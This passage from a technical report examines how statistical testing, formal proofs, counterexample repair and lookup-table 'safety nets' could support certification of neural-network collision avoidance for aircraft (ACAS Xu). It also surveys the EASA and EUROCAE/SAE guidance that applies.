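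If k out of n encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the estimated NMAC rate is k/n. The count varies by about √k from one set of n encounters to the next, so the relative error is about 1/√k. The error is about 10% with 100 failures and 5% with 400. Ten failures give an error of about 32%, whether they come from a thousand encounters or a billion.

With only a few failures, the error is lopsided, so the tester should use an exact interval. If the tests produced k failures, the interval runs from the expected count at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance to the expected count at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance.

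| Failures found | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing both ends of the interval by n gives a range of failure rates. A single failure in 1.5 million encounters is therefore consistent with any rate from about 0.02 to 3.7 failures per million.

### A clean batch from an unsafe controller

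Bak and Tran knew that the 45 networks were unsafe, because their backward search had already found encounters that end in an NMAC. Yet when they ran batches of 1.5 million random flights with changing altitude, they found only 0.07 failures per batch on average. The chance that a batch contains no failures is

$$e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93$$

About 93% of such batches would therefore find nothing wrong.

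A tester who found no failures in one batch would get an upper limit of two failures per million flights. The true rate for these random flights is about 0.047 per million, so the limit is correct, though it is 43 times the true rate. The tester would be wrong to conclude that no failures exist.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 3/p runs, where p is the probability of failure per run. If p is 0.047 per million, that is about 64 million runs, or 43 batches. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only seven failures in 150 million runs. The confidence interval for seven failures gives a range of 31 million to 160 million runs.

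At equal altitude, the same networks averaged 17.07 failures per batch, and the chance of a batch with no failures is about 4 in 100 million. How a tester divides the runs between the two conditions matters more here than the total number of runs. A tester who splits 1.5 million runs evenly would expect eight or nine failures, but one who puts them all into flights with changing altitude would probably see none.

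### From encounters to flight hours

Aviation requirements usually give a rate per flight hour, so the tester has to multiply the failure rate per encounter by the encounter rate. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, give an American average of 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, or one every 61 hours. Here is the calculation for a hypothetical clean test:

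| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| clean encounters | 1.5 million | assumed |
| NMACs per encounter | at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ | rule of three |
| encounters per flight hour | 0.0163 | US radar data; assumed to fit this aircraft |
| NMACs per flight hour | at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | product |
| collisions per NMAC | 0.1 | assumed, from the estimate of fewer than one in ten |
| collisions per flight hour | at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | product |

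The last figure is one collision in about 300 million flight hours. Jet transports now collide about once in 650 million flight hours, so this test could not show that the controller matches the current collision rate. Showing that would take about 3.2 million encounters without a failure.

The encounter rate can change the limit as much as the controller does. European studies found 0.0023 encounters per flight hour, a seventh of the American figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lighter traffic and less visual flying. With the European rate, the same test would give a limit one-seventh as high. The two rates come from different encounter models, so the tester must use the rate that belongs to the model that generated the test.

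Another possible error is a factor of two, because the American rate is the number of encounters divided by the flight hours of all aircraft, and every encounter involves two aircraft. A single aircraft therefore has an encounter about every 31 hours, and its NMAC rate is twice the figure in the table.

Bak and Tran's failure rates can't go into this calculation at all, because they come from uniform samples.

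### Comparing two versions on the same encounters

The final version of the 45 networks had about 21 fewer NMACs than the lookup table in 10 million simulated encounters, if all encounters had equal weight. In two separate tests with about 1,450 NMACs each, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, because the random error in the difference is about 54. A paired test can detect much smaller differences. The tester runs the networks and the table through the same encounters, with the same sensor errors and pilot delays, and looks only at the encounters that end differently.

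Let b be the number of encounters in which only the old version has an NMAC, and c the number in which only the new one does. If the versions were equally safe, b and c would differ only by chance. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. In these two invented results, the totals are identical but the evidence is not:

| | Result A | Result B |
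|---|---|---|
| NMACs with the old version | 100 | 100 |
| NMACs with the new version | 90 | 90 |
| prevented by the new version (b) | 12 | 55 |
| caused by the new version (c) | 2 | 45 |
| z | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Result A is good evidence of an improvement. In result B, the new version behaves very differently from the old one, and the drop of ten NMACs could easily be due to chance. The 45 new NMACs also deserve investigation, regardless of the total.

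Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar used pairing to decide whether airliners should move from version 7.0 of TCAS to version 7.1. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse a climb or descend advisory when an encounter was going wrong. Investigators believe this contributed to a near miss over Japan in 2001 and to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Version 7.1 changed the reversal logic and replaced the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which pilots too often followed in the wrong direction, with "level off, level off".

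The team ran both versions through 500,000 weighted encounters from the Lincoln correlated model. Under their importance sampling rules, about 45% of the encounters were on course for an NMAC, compared with 0.3% in the model itself. The last two columns count NMACs per billion flight hours.

| Situation | Risk ratio, 7.0 | Risk ratio, 7.1 | Prevented by upgrading | Caused by upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
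| both aircraft have TCAS, both crews respond | 1.61% | 1.59% | 11.8 | 0.67 |
| both have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 187 | 6.3 |
| intruder has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 105 | 1.6 |

(The accompanying text says that remaining with version 7.0 is about 3.7 times as risky as upgrading in the second situation and 8 times in the third. The figures in the table give 30 and 66 times.)

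When both crews respond, the risk ratios differ by 0.02 percentage points. In 500,000 encounters drawn without importance sampling, each version would have about 25 NMACs, and the expected difference would be a third of one NMAC. Two separate tests would need roughly a billion encounters each to detect this difference. A paired test, which runs both versions on the same encounters, would need about 7 million, because in that many encounters the upgrade would prevent about five NMACs and probably cause none. Importance sampling further reduces the number of encounters needed.

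The team also compared vertical miss distances, a measure that uses information even from encounters that were never close to an NMAC. When one crew ignored its advisories, version 7.1 gave the larger distance in 91% of the encounters where the two versions' distances differed. Against intruders without TCAS, the figure was 92%.

A paired test can also check that a change has no effect. In the same study, the team ran 500,000 encounters with and without a small change to the display logic, in seven combinations of equipment and pilot response, and no outcome differed. By the rule of three, the change affects fewer than about six in a million encounters of the kind sampled. The seven combinations reused the same encounters, so they do not make this limit seven times lower. The limit also applies only to encounters with a single intruder, whereas the display problem arises when an aircraft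 is between two others.

### A wrong mix of encounters

A confidence interval accounts only for random error from sampling encounters. TCAS version 7.0 has a risk ratio against intruders without TCAS of 12.46% on the American encounter model and 23.1% on a European one. More simulations would narrow the interval around each figure but would not reduce the difference between them.

Espindle and colleagues point out that the European model contains more climbing and descending aircraft, which are harder for TCAS to track. In the American model, the risk ratio is 10.81% against level intruders and 16.10% against climbing or descending ones. The share of level flight cannot explain the whole gap between the two models' risk ratios, because the American ratio would rise only to 16.10% even if no intruder flew level. The models must also differ in other ways that affect the ratio, such as how sharply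 aircraft manoeuvre.

If real traffic contains a dangerous type of encounter r times as often as the model does, that type's share of the failure rate is also r times as high. A type that the model leaves out completely is worse. Suppose it makes up a share s of real encounters. After a clean test of n encounters, the most the tester can say is

$$p_{\text{real}} \le (1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s$$

The second term does not shrink as n grows. The Lincoln correlated model leaves out parallel-runway approaches, which would make up about 2.6% of its encounters if they were included. If the controller were active during such approaches, the limit after 1.5 million clean encounters would be 2.6%, not two per million. This limit assumes the worst case, that every parallel approach ends in an NMAC. Ruling out that case requires evidence about parallel approaches, which more tests from the same model would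 not provide.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about software in general in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and they knew of no method for converting a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

### Errors in the simulator

Different simulators can give different risk ratios for the same encounter model. Kuchar's *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* compares results for TCAS from four organisations. On a model from the International Civil Aviation Organization, their risk ratios were 2.8%, 1.1%, 1.5% and 1.8%. The last three organisations also used a European model, on which their ratios were 2.99%, 3.68% and 3.60%. Kuchar considers this good agreement, and it is enough to show that TCAS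 prevents most NMACs, but the variation between simulators would hide a difference like the one between versions 7.0 and 7.1. A paired test avoids much of this problem by using one simulator for both versions.

Kuchar also plots the estimated NMAC probabilities against the number of runs, and they largely converge after about 80,000. But a levelled curve can be misleading for the rarer result. Assuming a baseline of 0.003 NMACs per encounter and a risk ratio of 3.6%, 80,000 runs that recorded only whether an NMAC occurred would contain about 240 NMACs without the system and nine with it, and the error in the second count would be about a third. Kuchar's simulator is more precise because it calculates the probability of an NMAC for each run.

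Some simulator errors scale the result by a known factor. If checking positions once a second misses a fifth of all NMACs, the tester can divide the measured rate by 0.8. An error that hides a whole type of failure has the same effect as a missing type of encounter, because more tests can't lower the limit below a certain value. To support a claim of one failure in a billion, the tester needs reason to believe that the simulator wrongly reports a safe outcome less than once in a billion.

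Conditions outside the simulation matter too. The ratios that Kuchar compares assume that all the equipment works, that the intruder also has TCAS, and that pilots respond in the standard way. Analysts relax these assumptions with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual events such as a failed display or a slow pilot. The calculation is a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{NMAC}) = \sum P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{situation})\, P(\text{situation})$$

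For example, if one of the two crews ignored TCAS 7.0 in 10% of encounters (an assumed value), the risk ratio would be 0.9 × 1.61% + 0.1 × 9.85%, or 2.4% instead of 1.6%. The European fault tree has 61 such event probabilities, and with all of them included, the risk ratio came to 27.2%. Millions of further simulations would not make these probabilities more accurate.

### Repeated and reused tests

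The rule of three assumes that every test is a fresh, independent draw. Stroeve's million runs per set were 50,000 encounters repeated 20 times each with new random errors. If ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same encounter, a million such runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 19\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, that is about 95,000. If repeats always ended the same way, it would be 50,000, and a clean result would give a limit of 60 per million instead of 3. Counting every second of flight as a separate test would be a more extreme version of the same mistake, because each decision depends heavily on the one before.

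Developers can also bias a test by using it to improve the controller. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between evaluating the logic and adjusting it. This is a sensible way to design a system, but the encounters that guided the adjustments no longer give an unbiased measure of the adjusted logic.

If the 45 networks fail 17 times in a batch of 1.5 million flights at equal altitude, a developer could add an exception for each failed flight, and the controller would then pass the whole batch. The rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of two per million, but the rate on new flights would still be about 11 per million.

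Choosing the best of many versions has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose 20 equally safe versions are tested separately, and each test produces 100 NMACs on average. By luck alone, the best version will have about 81. Its developers would report a 19% improvement that would disappear in the next test.

Repeating a test until the controller passes also breaks the rule, even with new encounters each time. A controller that fails in two encounters per million has a 5% chance of passing a batch of 1.5 million. Over 20 batches, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The tester therefore has to report every batch, including failed ones.

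Testers can avoid the problem of reuse by keeping a final set of encounters that no one has used for tuning. This is easy with an encounter model, because they can draw a new set at any time, but harder with recorded traffic, which is limited. However, new draws from the same model cannot reveal that developers have tuned the controller to that model's errors. Testing on a second encounter model, built from different data, gives some protection against this.

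### Can testing establish ultra-high reliability?

Software engineers were debating how much confidence testing can give long before anyone proposed a neural network for ACAS Xu. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

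Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In their data from a command and control system, the testing time needed was 22 times the mean time to failure when that mean reached 289 units, and 70 times when it reached 1,054. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests are weaker evidence about the fixed system. Retraining a neural network is an extreme case, since it can change the output for any input.

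They do not conclude that such strict requirements are pointless. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of experiencing that failure at least once, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. They add that systems with such infrequent inputs are not usually real-time systems.

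Collision avoidance logic may come close to this exception. The networks make a decision every second, but the only information carried over from earlier decisions is the previous advisory, and each encounter starts from clear of conflict. A whole encounter can therefore count as one input, and encounters occur about once every 61 flight hours. Showing fewer than one NMAC per billion flight hours would take about 49 million encounters without an NMAC, or two weeks at the speed of Stroeve's simulator. For the decision logic, the main difficulty is therefore showing that the simulated encounters match real ones closely enough to support such a low estimate, rather than finding enough computing time. Simulating the logic also does not test the installed equipment, which may have faults that appear only after many hours of continuous running.

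The tests are also unlikely to finish without an NMAC. Julian and colleagues measured a rate of about 1.45 NMACs per 10,000 encounters for the 45 networks. At that rate, 49 million encounters would contain about 7,000 NMACs. Some of those may be impossible for any controller to prevent, but they still count as failures under the rule of three.

Duplicating the controller would not solve the problem either. Two independent systems that each fail once in 30,000 encounters would fail together about once in a billion encounters. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Independence would be especially doubtful for two networks trained on the same table, since both would reproduce its errors.

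Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measuring reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

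### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior probability, based on what the tester already has reason to believe, and updates it with the results. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that safety claims are rarely certain and will continue to depend partly on expert judgement, and that engineers should treat this uncertainty formally.

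Suppose the design evidence justifies a 90% probability that a controller never fails in the encounters under test. In the other 10% of cases, assume the hardest fault to detect, with a failure rate just above one in a billion. After n clean encounters, the remaining doubt is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-n/10^9}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-n/10^9}}$$

This falls to 5% after about 750 million encounters, a quarter of the 3 billion that the rule of three requires.

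The saving depends on the kind of belief the evidence supports. If the experts were 90% sure only that the rate is below one in a billion, the true rate might be just under that limit. A test with no failures would then be almost equally likely whether they were right or wrong, so the doubt would stay near 10% however long the test. A belief that the software is perfect is more useful than a belief that it is very good. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a doctoral thesis, deals with claims of perfection.

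The conclusion can also depend heavily on assumptions about faulty controllers. Suppose a controller has a 50% prior probability of being perfect and completes 1.5 million flights without a failure. If a faulty controller would fail as rarely as the 45 networks do when altitude is changing, the probability that this one is faulty falls only from 50% to 48%. If faulty controllers' failure rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that probability would fall below one in a million, because almost all faulty controllers would have failed the test. The data are the same in both cases, so a Bayesian claim needs good reasons for its prior. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but in 1993 they judged that the increase was too small to meet ultra-high reliability requirements.

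For the 45 networks over their whole operating range, the probability of perfection is zero, because researchers have found counterexamples. Proofs about parts of the range can still reduce the number of tests. If a proof covers a share c of the encounters, the tester can run all n tests on the rest, and a clean result gives an overall limit of

$$p \le (1-c)\,\frac{3}{n}$$

Clavière and colleagues proved 90.3% of their starting states safe. If encounters began evenly across all the starting states, supporting a limit of one violation per billion encounters would take about 290 million clean tests of the remaining 9.7%, instead of 3 billion across all the states. This saving does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the tests must use the same assumptions as the proof. For example, a proof that assumes intruders fly straight does not reduce the testing needed for intruders that turn.

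## Can a network with known failures be made fit for certification?

Engineers can correct failures found in testing by retraining the network or overriding its output. A small override table can guarantee that the controller gives the same advisory as the original lookup table at every grid point. Matching the lookup table at those points does not show that the aircraft stay apart. The European documents that would govern a neural controller are also still partly in draft.

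### Retraining on counterexamples

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a method that alternates between finding violations and removing them:

1. A solver searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the repair is finished.
2. Otherwise, the program adds this input to its list of counterexamples.
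3. It adjusts the network's parameters θ until the network satisfies the property at every input on the list, then returns to step 1.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i;\theta) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every counterexample } x_i$$

Here f is at least zero when the network satisfies the property, and J is the quantity the repair minimizes, such as the training error or the distance from the original parameters.

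Repair can fail to finish on the small network from the section on single decisions, whose output equals x for x between 0 and 1. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.5, and the repair may change only one weight w, so that the output becomes wx. If the solver returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the smallest repair is w = 0.5, and the next search proves the property. If it returns x = 0.8, the smallest repair is w = 0.625, which still fails for every x above 0.8. The solver could then return 0.85, 0.875, 0.8875 and so on in later rounds, never reaching 0.9, and the repair would never finish.

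Boetius and colleagues prove that the method always finishes for some simple models, including a single ReLU neuron. They also show that it can run forever if there is no restriction on which counterexample the solver returns. For full networks and properties with bounded input ranges, such as those for ACAS Xu, they could not determine whether it always finishes, even when the solver always returns the worst counterexample.

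In their experiments on ACAS Xu networks, however, repairs were consistently faster with solvers that stopped at the first counterexample than with solvers that looked for the worst one. Using the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding it usually took more time than this saved.

The repair can also change outputs that were never wrong. In the small example, the output at x = 0.4 falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the original output was within the limit. There are more ways to avoid such side effects in a network with 13,305 parameters, but Leino, Fromherz and colleagues warn in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) that repairing a network's parameters can reduce its accuracy on inputs the property doesn't cover. After a repair, the tester therefore has to compare the whole network with the table again and repeat the simulations.

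Before repairing a network, someone has to decide whether the network or the property is at fault. For example, retraining the networks that violated property 2 would enforce that rule even though the people who wrote it later judged the violations acceptable.

A closed-loop failure is harder to repair in this way because there may be no single wrong output. In Bak and Tran's tail chase, the network kept the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, ending in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), but the NMAC does not show which of the network's decisions to change.

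### A layer that enforces the properties

Leino and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a final layer that checks the network's scores every time it runs. The layer determines which properties apply to the current input. If the scores satisfy them, it passes the scores on unchanged. Otherwise, it reorders the scores to satisfy the properties, keeping as much of the original order as possible. It returns no answer only if the properties contradict each other at that input.

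This works for nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties. The exception is property 1, which limits the value of a score instead of its rank.

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's first choice whenever the properties allow it, so it can reduce accuracy only where a property forbids the table's advisory. On three benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, the layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds per run. That is negligible for a system that issues one advisory a second, although an aircraft's processor would probably be slower than the research hardware.

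The layer enforces only what the properties require. Property 3 forbids clear of conflict when a fast intruder is nearly head-on, but does not specify which way or how hard to turn. If the network wrongly ranks clear of conflict first and weak left second, the layer can satisfy the property by swapping them, even if the table's advisory is strong right.

A further gap arises because ACAS Xu averages scores over several possible states. Suppose the tracker considers two states equally likely, both inside the region of property 3, and lower scores are better:

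| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| State B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The scores obey the property in each state, so the layer doesn't change them. But "clear of conflict" has the best average score, so the system issues that advisory. To prevent this, engineers would have to enforce the property on the averages as well.

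### A small table that overrides the network

A safety net guards against every known disagreement between the network and the lookup table, not just violations of a few properties. Engineers compare the two and, wherever the network differs, store the lookup table's answer in a smaller table. The controller checks this smaller table before it runs the network.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed the idea for the horizontal logic in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). According to Christensen and colleagues, the team divided the state space into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid. For each box, they used DeepPoly, a fast verification tool, to try to prove that the network gave only advisories consistent with the table. They then used two other solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided. Any box without a proof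 went into the safety net. The study covered 304,000 boxes, with τ (the time to loss of vertical separation) fixed at zero and the two aircraft at 438 and 414 ft/s.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published a different version in August 2026. They used the open-source systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and checked individual grid points instead of boxes:

1. Train each network to name the table's best advisory, without reproducing the scores.
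2. Run the network at every grid point.
3. Store each point where its advisory is wrong, together with the right one.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the safety net, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

The horizontal grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 points for each of 40 networks. The vertical one has 4,053,465 points for each of nine networks. (A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.)

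| | Damour and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues, horizontal | Christensen and colleagues, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million points | 36.5 million points |
| Fixed variables | both speeds, τ | both speeds | none |
| Agreement before correction | 95.4–95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 39–162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

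The newer horizontal study covers all eight values of τ but only one speed, 200 ft/s for both aircraft. Christensen and colleagues attribute the 122 MB in the table to large networks, but they report a width of only 50 neurons per layer. The original 45 networks have the same width and take up 2.4 MB in total, so one of the units may be wrong.

The original HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks matched their tables 97.9% and 94.9% of the time, so the new networks are more accurate even without the safety net. The new networks have more neurons and learn only the best advisory, and Christensen and colleagues trained each one five times and kept the best result. The researchers suspect that many of the remaining horizontal errors come from the jump in the angles between −180 and 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran blamed for one of the NMACs they found. Giving the network the sine and cosine of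 each angle would remove the jump.

### How much space does it save?

Christensen and colleagues report that their horizontal safety net and networks together take up almost a thousandth of the space of a 4 GiB table. But that table is for ACAS X, not for the much smaller HorizontalCAS. Since their controller rounds every state to a grid point and outputs only the name of an advisory, a plain list with one byte per grid point would do the same job:

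| | Networks and safety net | List of advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 4.76 MiB | 2.05 MiB |
| Vertical | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The networks therefore save no space in these two demonstrations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical total to about 20 MiB, but the list would also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte can encode any one of the nine advisories.

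Networks could save space in the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate has about 1.2 billion states for each network. With 40 networks, a list with one byte per state would take up 48 GB. If the networks were wrong at 0.35% of the points, as in the horizontal study, the safety net would have 168 million entries. At five bytes each, the entries would take up 840 MB, which is still more than the 512 MB in the flight computer used for comparison. Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes are not estimates for a production system.

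Training the networks to output only the best advisory also discards the scores, which ACAS X needs when the state is uncertain or several intruders are nearby. Katz and colleagues explain that with several intruders, the system finds each advisory's worst score across the intruders and picks the advisory whose worst score is best. If the best response to one intruder is strong left and the best response to another is strong right, those two outputs aren't enough to determine whether a third advisory would be acceptable for both. A safety net could store scores instead of advisories, but its entries would be larger, and engineers would have to decide how large a score error counts as a disagreement.

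### Between the grid points

The two versions of the safety net give different guarantees. A proof for a box covers every state inside it, but a check at a grid point covers only that point. Christensen and colleagues therefore round the state before they use the network, so that it never receives an input they have not checked.

Rounding moves the gap to an earlier step, because the controller may now respond to the wrong intruder position. The horizontal grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At 7,000 ft, an intruder 4.5 degrees off the nose is about 550 ft to one side, but the controller treats it as straight ahead.

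The result can also differ from that of the original table. ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring grid points, which means that it blends their scores in proportion to distance. Suppose that these are the scores at two neighbouring distances, with higher scores better, as in HorizontalCAS:

| Distance | Turn | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 ft | 10 | 0 |
| 9,000 ft | 4 | 6 |

With interpolation, the two scores are equal at about 8,670 ft, so the system starts to turn there as the intruder approaches. With rounding, the turn starts at 8,000 ft. If the aircraft approach head-on at 200 ft/s each, rounding delays the turn by 1.7 seconds. Interpolation can also select an advisory that is not the best at either grid point. For example, a weak turn might rank second at both points, behind a strong turn at one and "clear of conflict" at the other, and still have the best interpolated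 score between them.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that rounding departs from the original design, and they leave a guarantee covering the continuous state space to future work. Their "100% correct" therefore means that the controller and the table agree at the grid points, and does not guarantee that an aircraft would fly the same path under both.

### Agreement with the table and collisions

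Christensen and colleagues treat the lookup table as the specification, so they count an advisory as correct if it matches the table. But a network that copied the table perfectly would also reproduce the NMACs that still occur when the table is used in simulation.

Forcing a network to agree with the table could increase the number of NMACs, since the single large network from 2016 had fewer than its table. Some of that advantage may come from the network's smoother behaviour between grid points, which a safety net with rounding would also remove.

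Adding a safety net also creates a new controller. Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proof for HorizontalCAS does not cover it, because that proof applies to their networks without rounding or overrides. A new proof should be easier, since the new controller can receive only about 2.15 million different inputs. Bak and Tran's backward search was designed for controllers that round their inputs, but it would need to be adapted to a grid of distances and bearings because its cells have curved edges.

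### What European guidance asks for

In a series of concept papers, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it expects "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model. Ordinary software assurance traces each requirement to lines of code, but a trained network has no line of code for a requirement such as "turn right when the intruder is on the left".

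Christensen and colleagues compare their safety net with the objectives in Issue 02 of the concept paper. The last column lists the gaps identified earlier in this section.

| Objective | Their argument | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04: give measurable limits on the error for new inputs | no uncorrected errors remain at any grid point | the effect of rounding |
| LM-10: verify the model against its requirements | the table is the requirement, and the check covers all of it | whether the table prevents NMACs |
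| LM-12 and LM-13: verify stability and robustness | the grid includes every corner and edge case | how a small sensor error changes the advisory |

This comparison is Christensen and colleagues' own assessment, not a decision by EASA. Their exhaustive check does address one difficulty, because it gives an exact count, while the usual statistical limits on a large network's error are too loose to be useful.

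EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03, which adds other techniques such as reinforcement learning and extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where a human may be remote or absent. That extension could matter for ACAS Xu because Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot first judges whether an advisory is safe to follow, but an unmanned aircraft might turn automatically. The new issue also splits LM-04 into one objective for limits set in advance and another for limits verified afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say that their exhaustive check meets the second objective, but that statistical limits are still too loose to meet the first for large networks.

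In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how that evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. Comparing the network with the table answers only part of the first question.

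EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026. The September paper lists the first proposal but not a second.

### The industry standard

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International (group G-34) and EUROCAE (working group WG-114), is writing a standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee began work in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

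The first edition may not cover a collision avoidance network. The committee's 2025 slides limit it to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which would include ACAS Xu. But the slides also limit it to assurance level C, on a scale that runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency, which would place collision avoidance above level C.

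In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) drafted an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, for ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, this case, like the safety net, treats the table as the specification, so exact agreement with the table counts as complete verification. Gabreau and colleagues based their argument on the unfinished standard and caution that parts of it may have to change.

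| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published in March 2024; guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August; not final |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | published on 10 November 2025; proposed rules |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| RTCA DO-386 / EUROCAE ED-275, for ACAS Xu | published in December 2020; table-based |

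### How ACAS X gained acceptance

The table-based ACAS X had to undergo several kinds of evaluation, and checking its agreement with a specification was only one of them. The design team used simulations to measure safety and alert rates and reported the results regularly to committees of RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE. According to Katz and colleagues, other organisations often evaluate such systems independently.

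In 279 scripted flight-test encounters with ACAS Xa, the team checked its simulation tools against real flights, collected pilots' opinions of the alerts and found several performance problems. These tests could not show that failures were rare, because even if all 279 encounters had ended safely, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1%. Katz and colleagues state that such tests are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

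Next, line pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in whatever traffic they met. These flights led to changes in the early warnings about nearby aircraft and in the software that tracks them. Testing only the decision logic, or a network that replaced it, would have missed the problems behind both changes.

Once the committees agree, RTCA and EUROCAE publish a performance standard that includes the logic as computer code. Aviation authorities then issue instructions for manufacturers, who must show that their equipment meets the requirements when installed on a particular type of aircraft. In service, ACAS X broadcasts a report whenever it tells a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers, operators and regulators study these reports for signs of faults.

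A manufacturer that replaced the table with a network would be changing the logic in the published standard. It would probably have to show that the network is equivalent to the table or persuade the committees to change the standard. A safety net would help show equivalence, but the manufacturer would also have to account for interpolation, uncertain states and multiple intruders. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes that cover the whole system in which the network operates.
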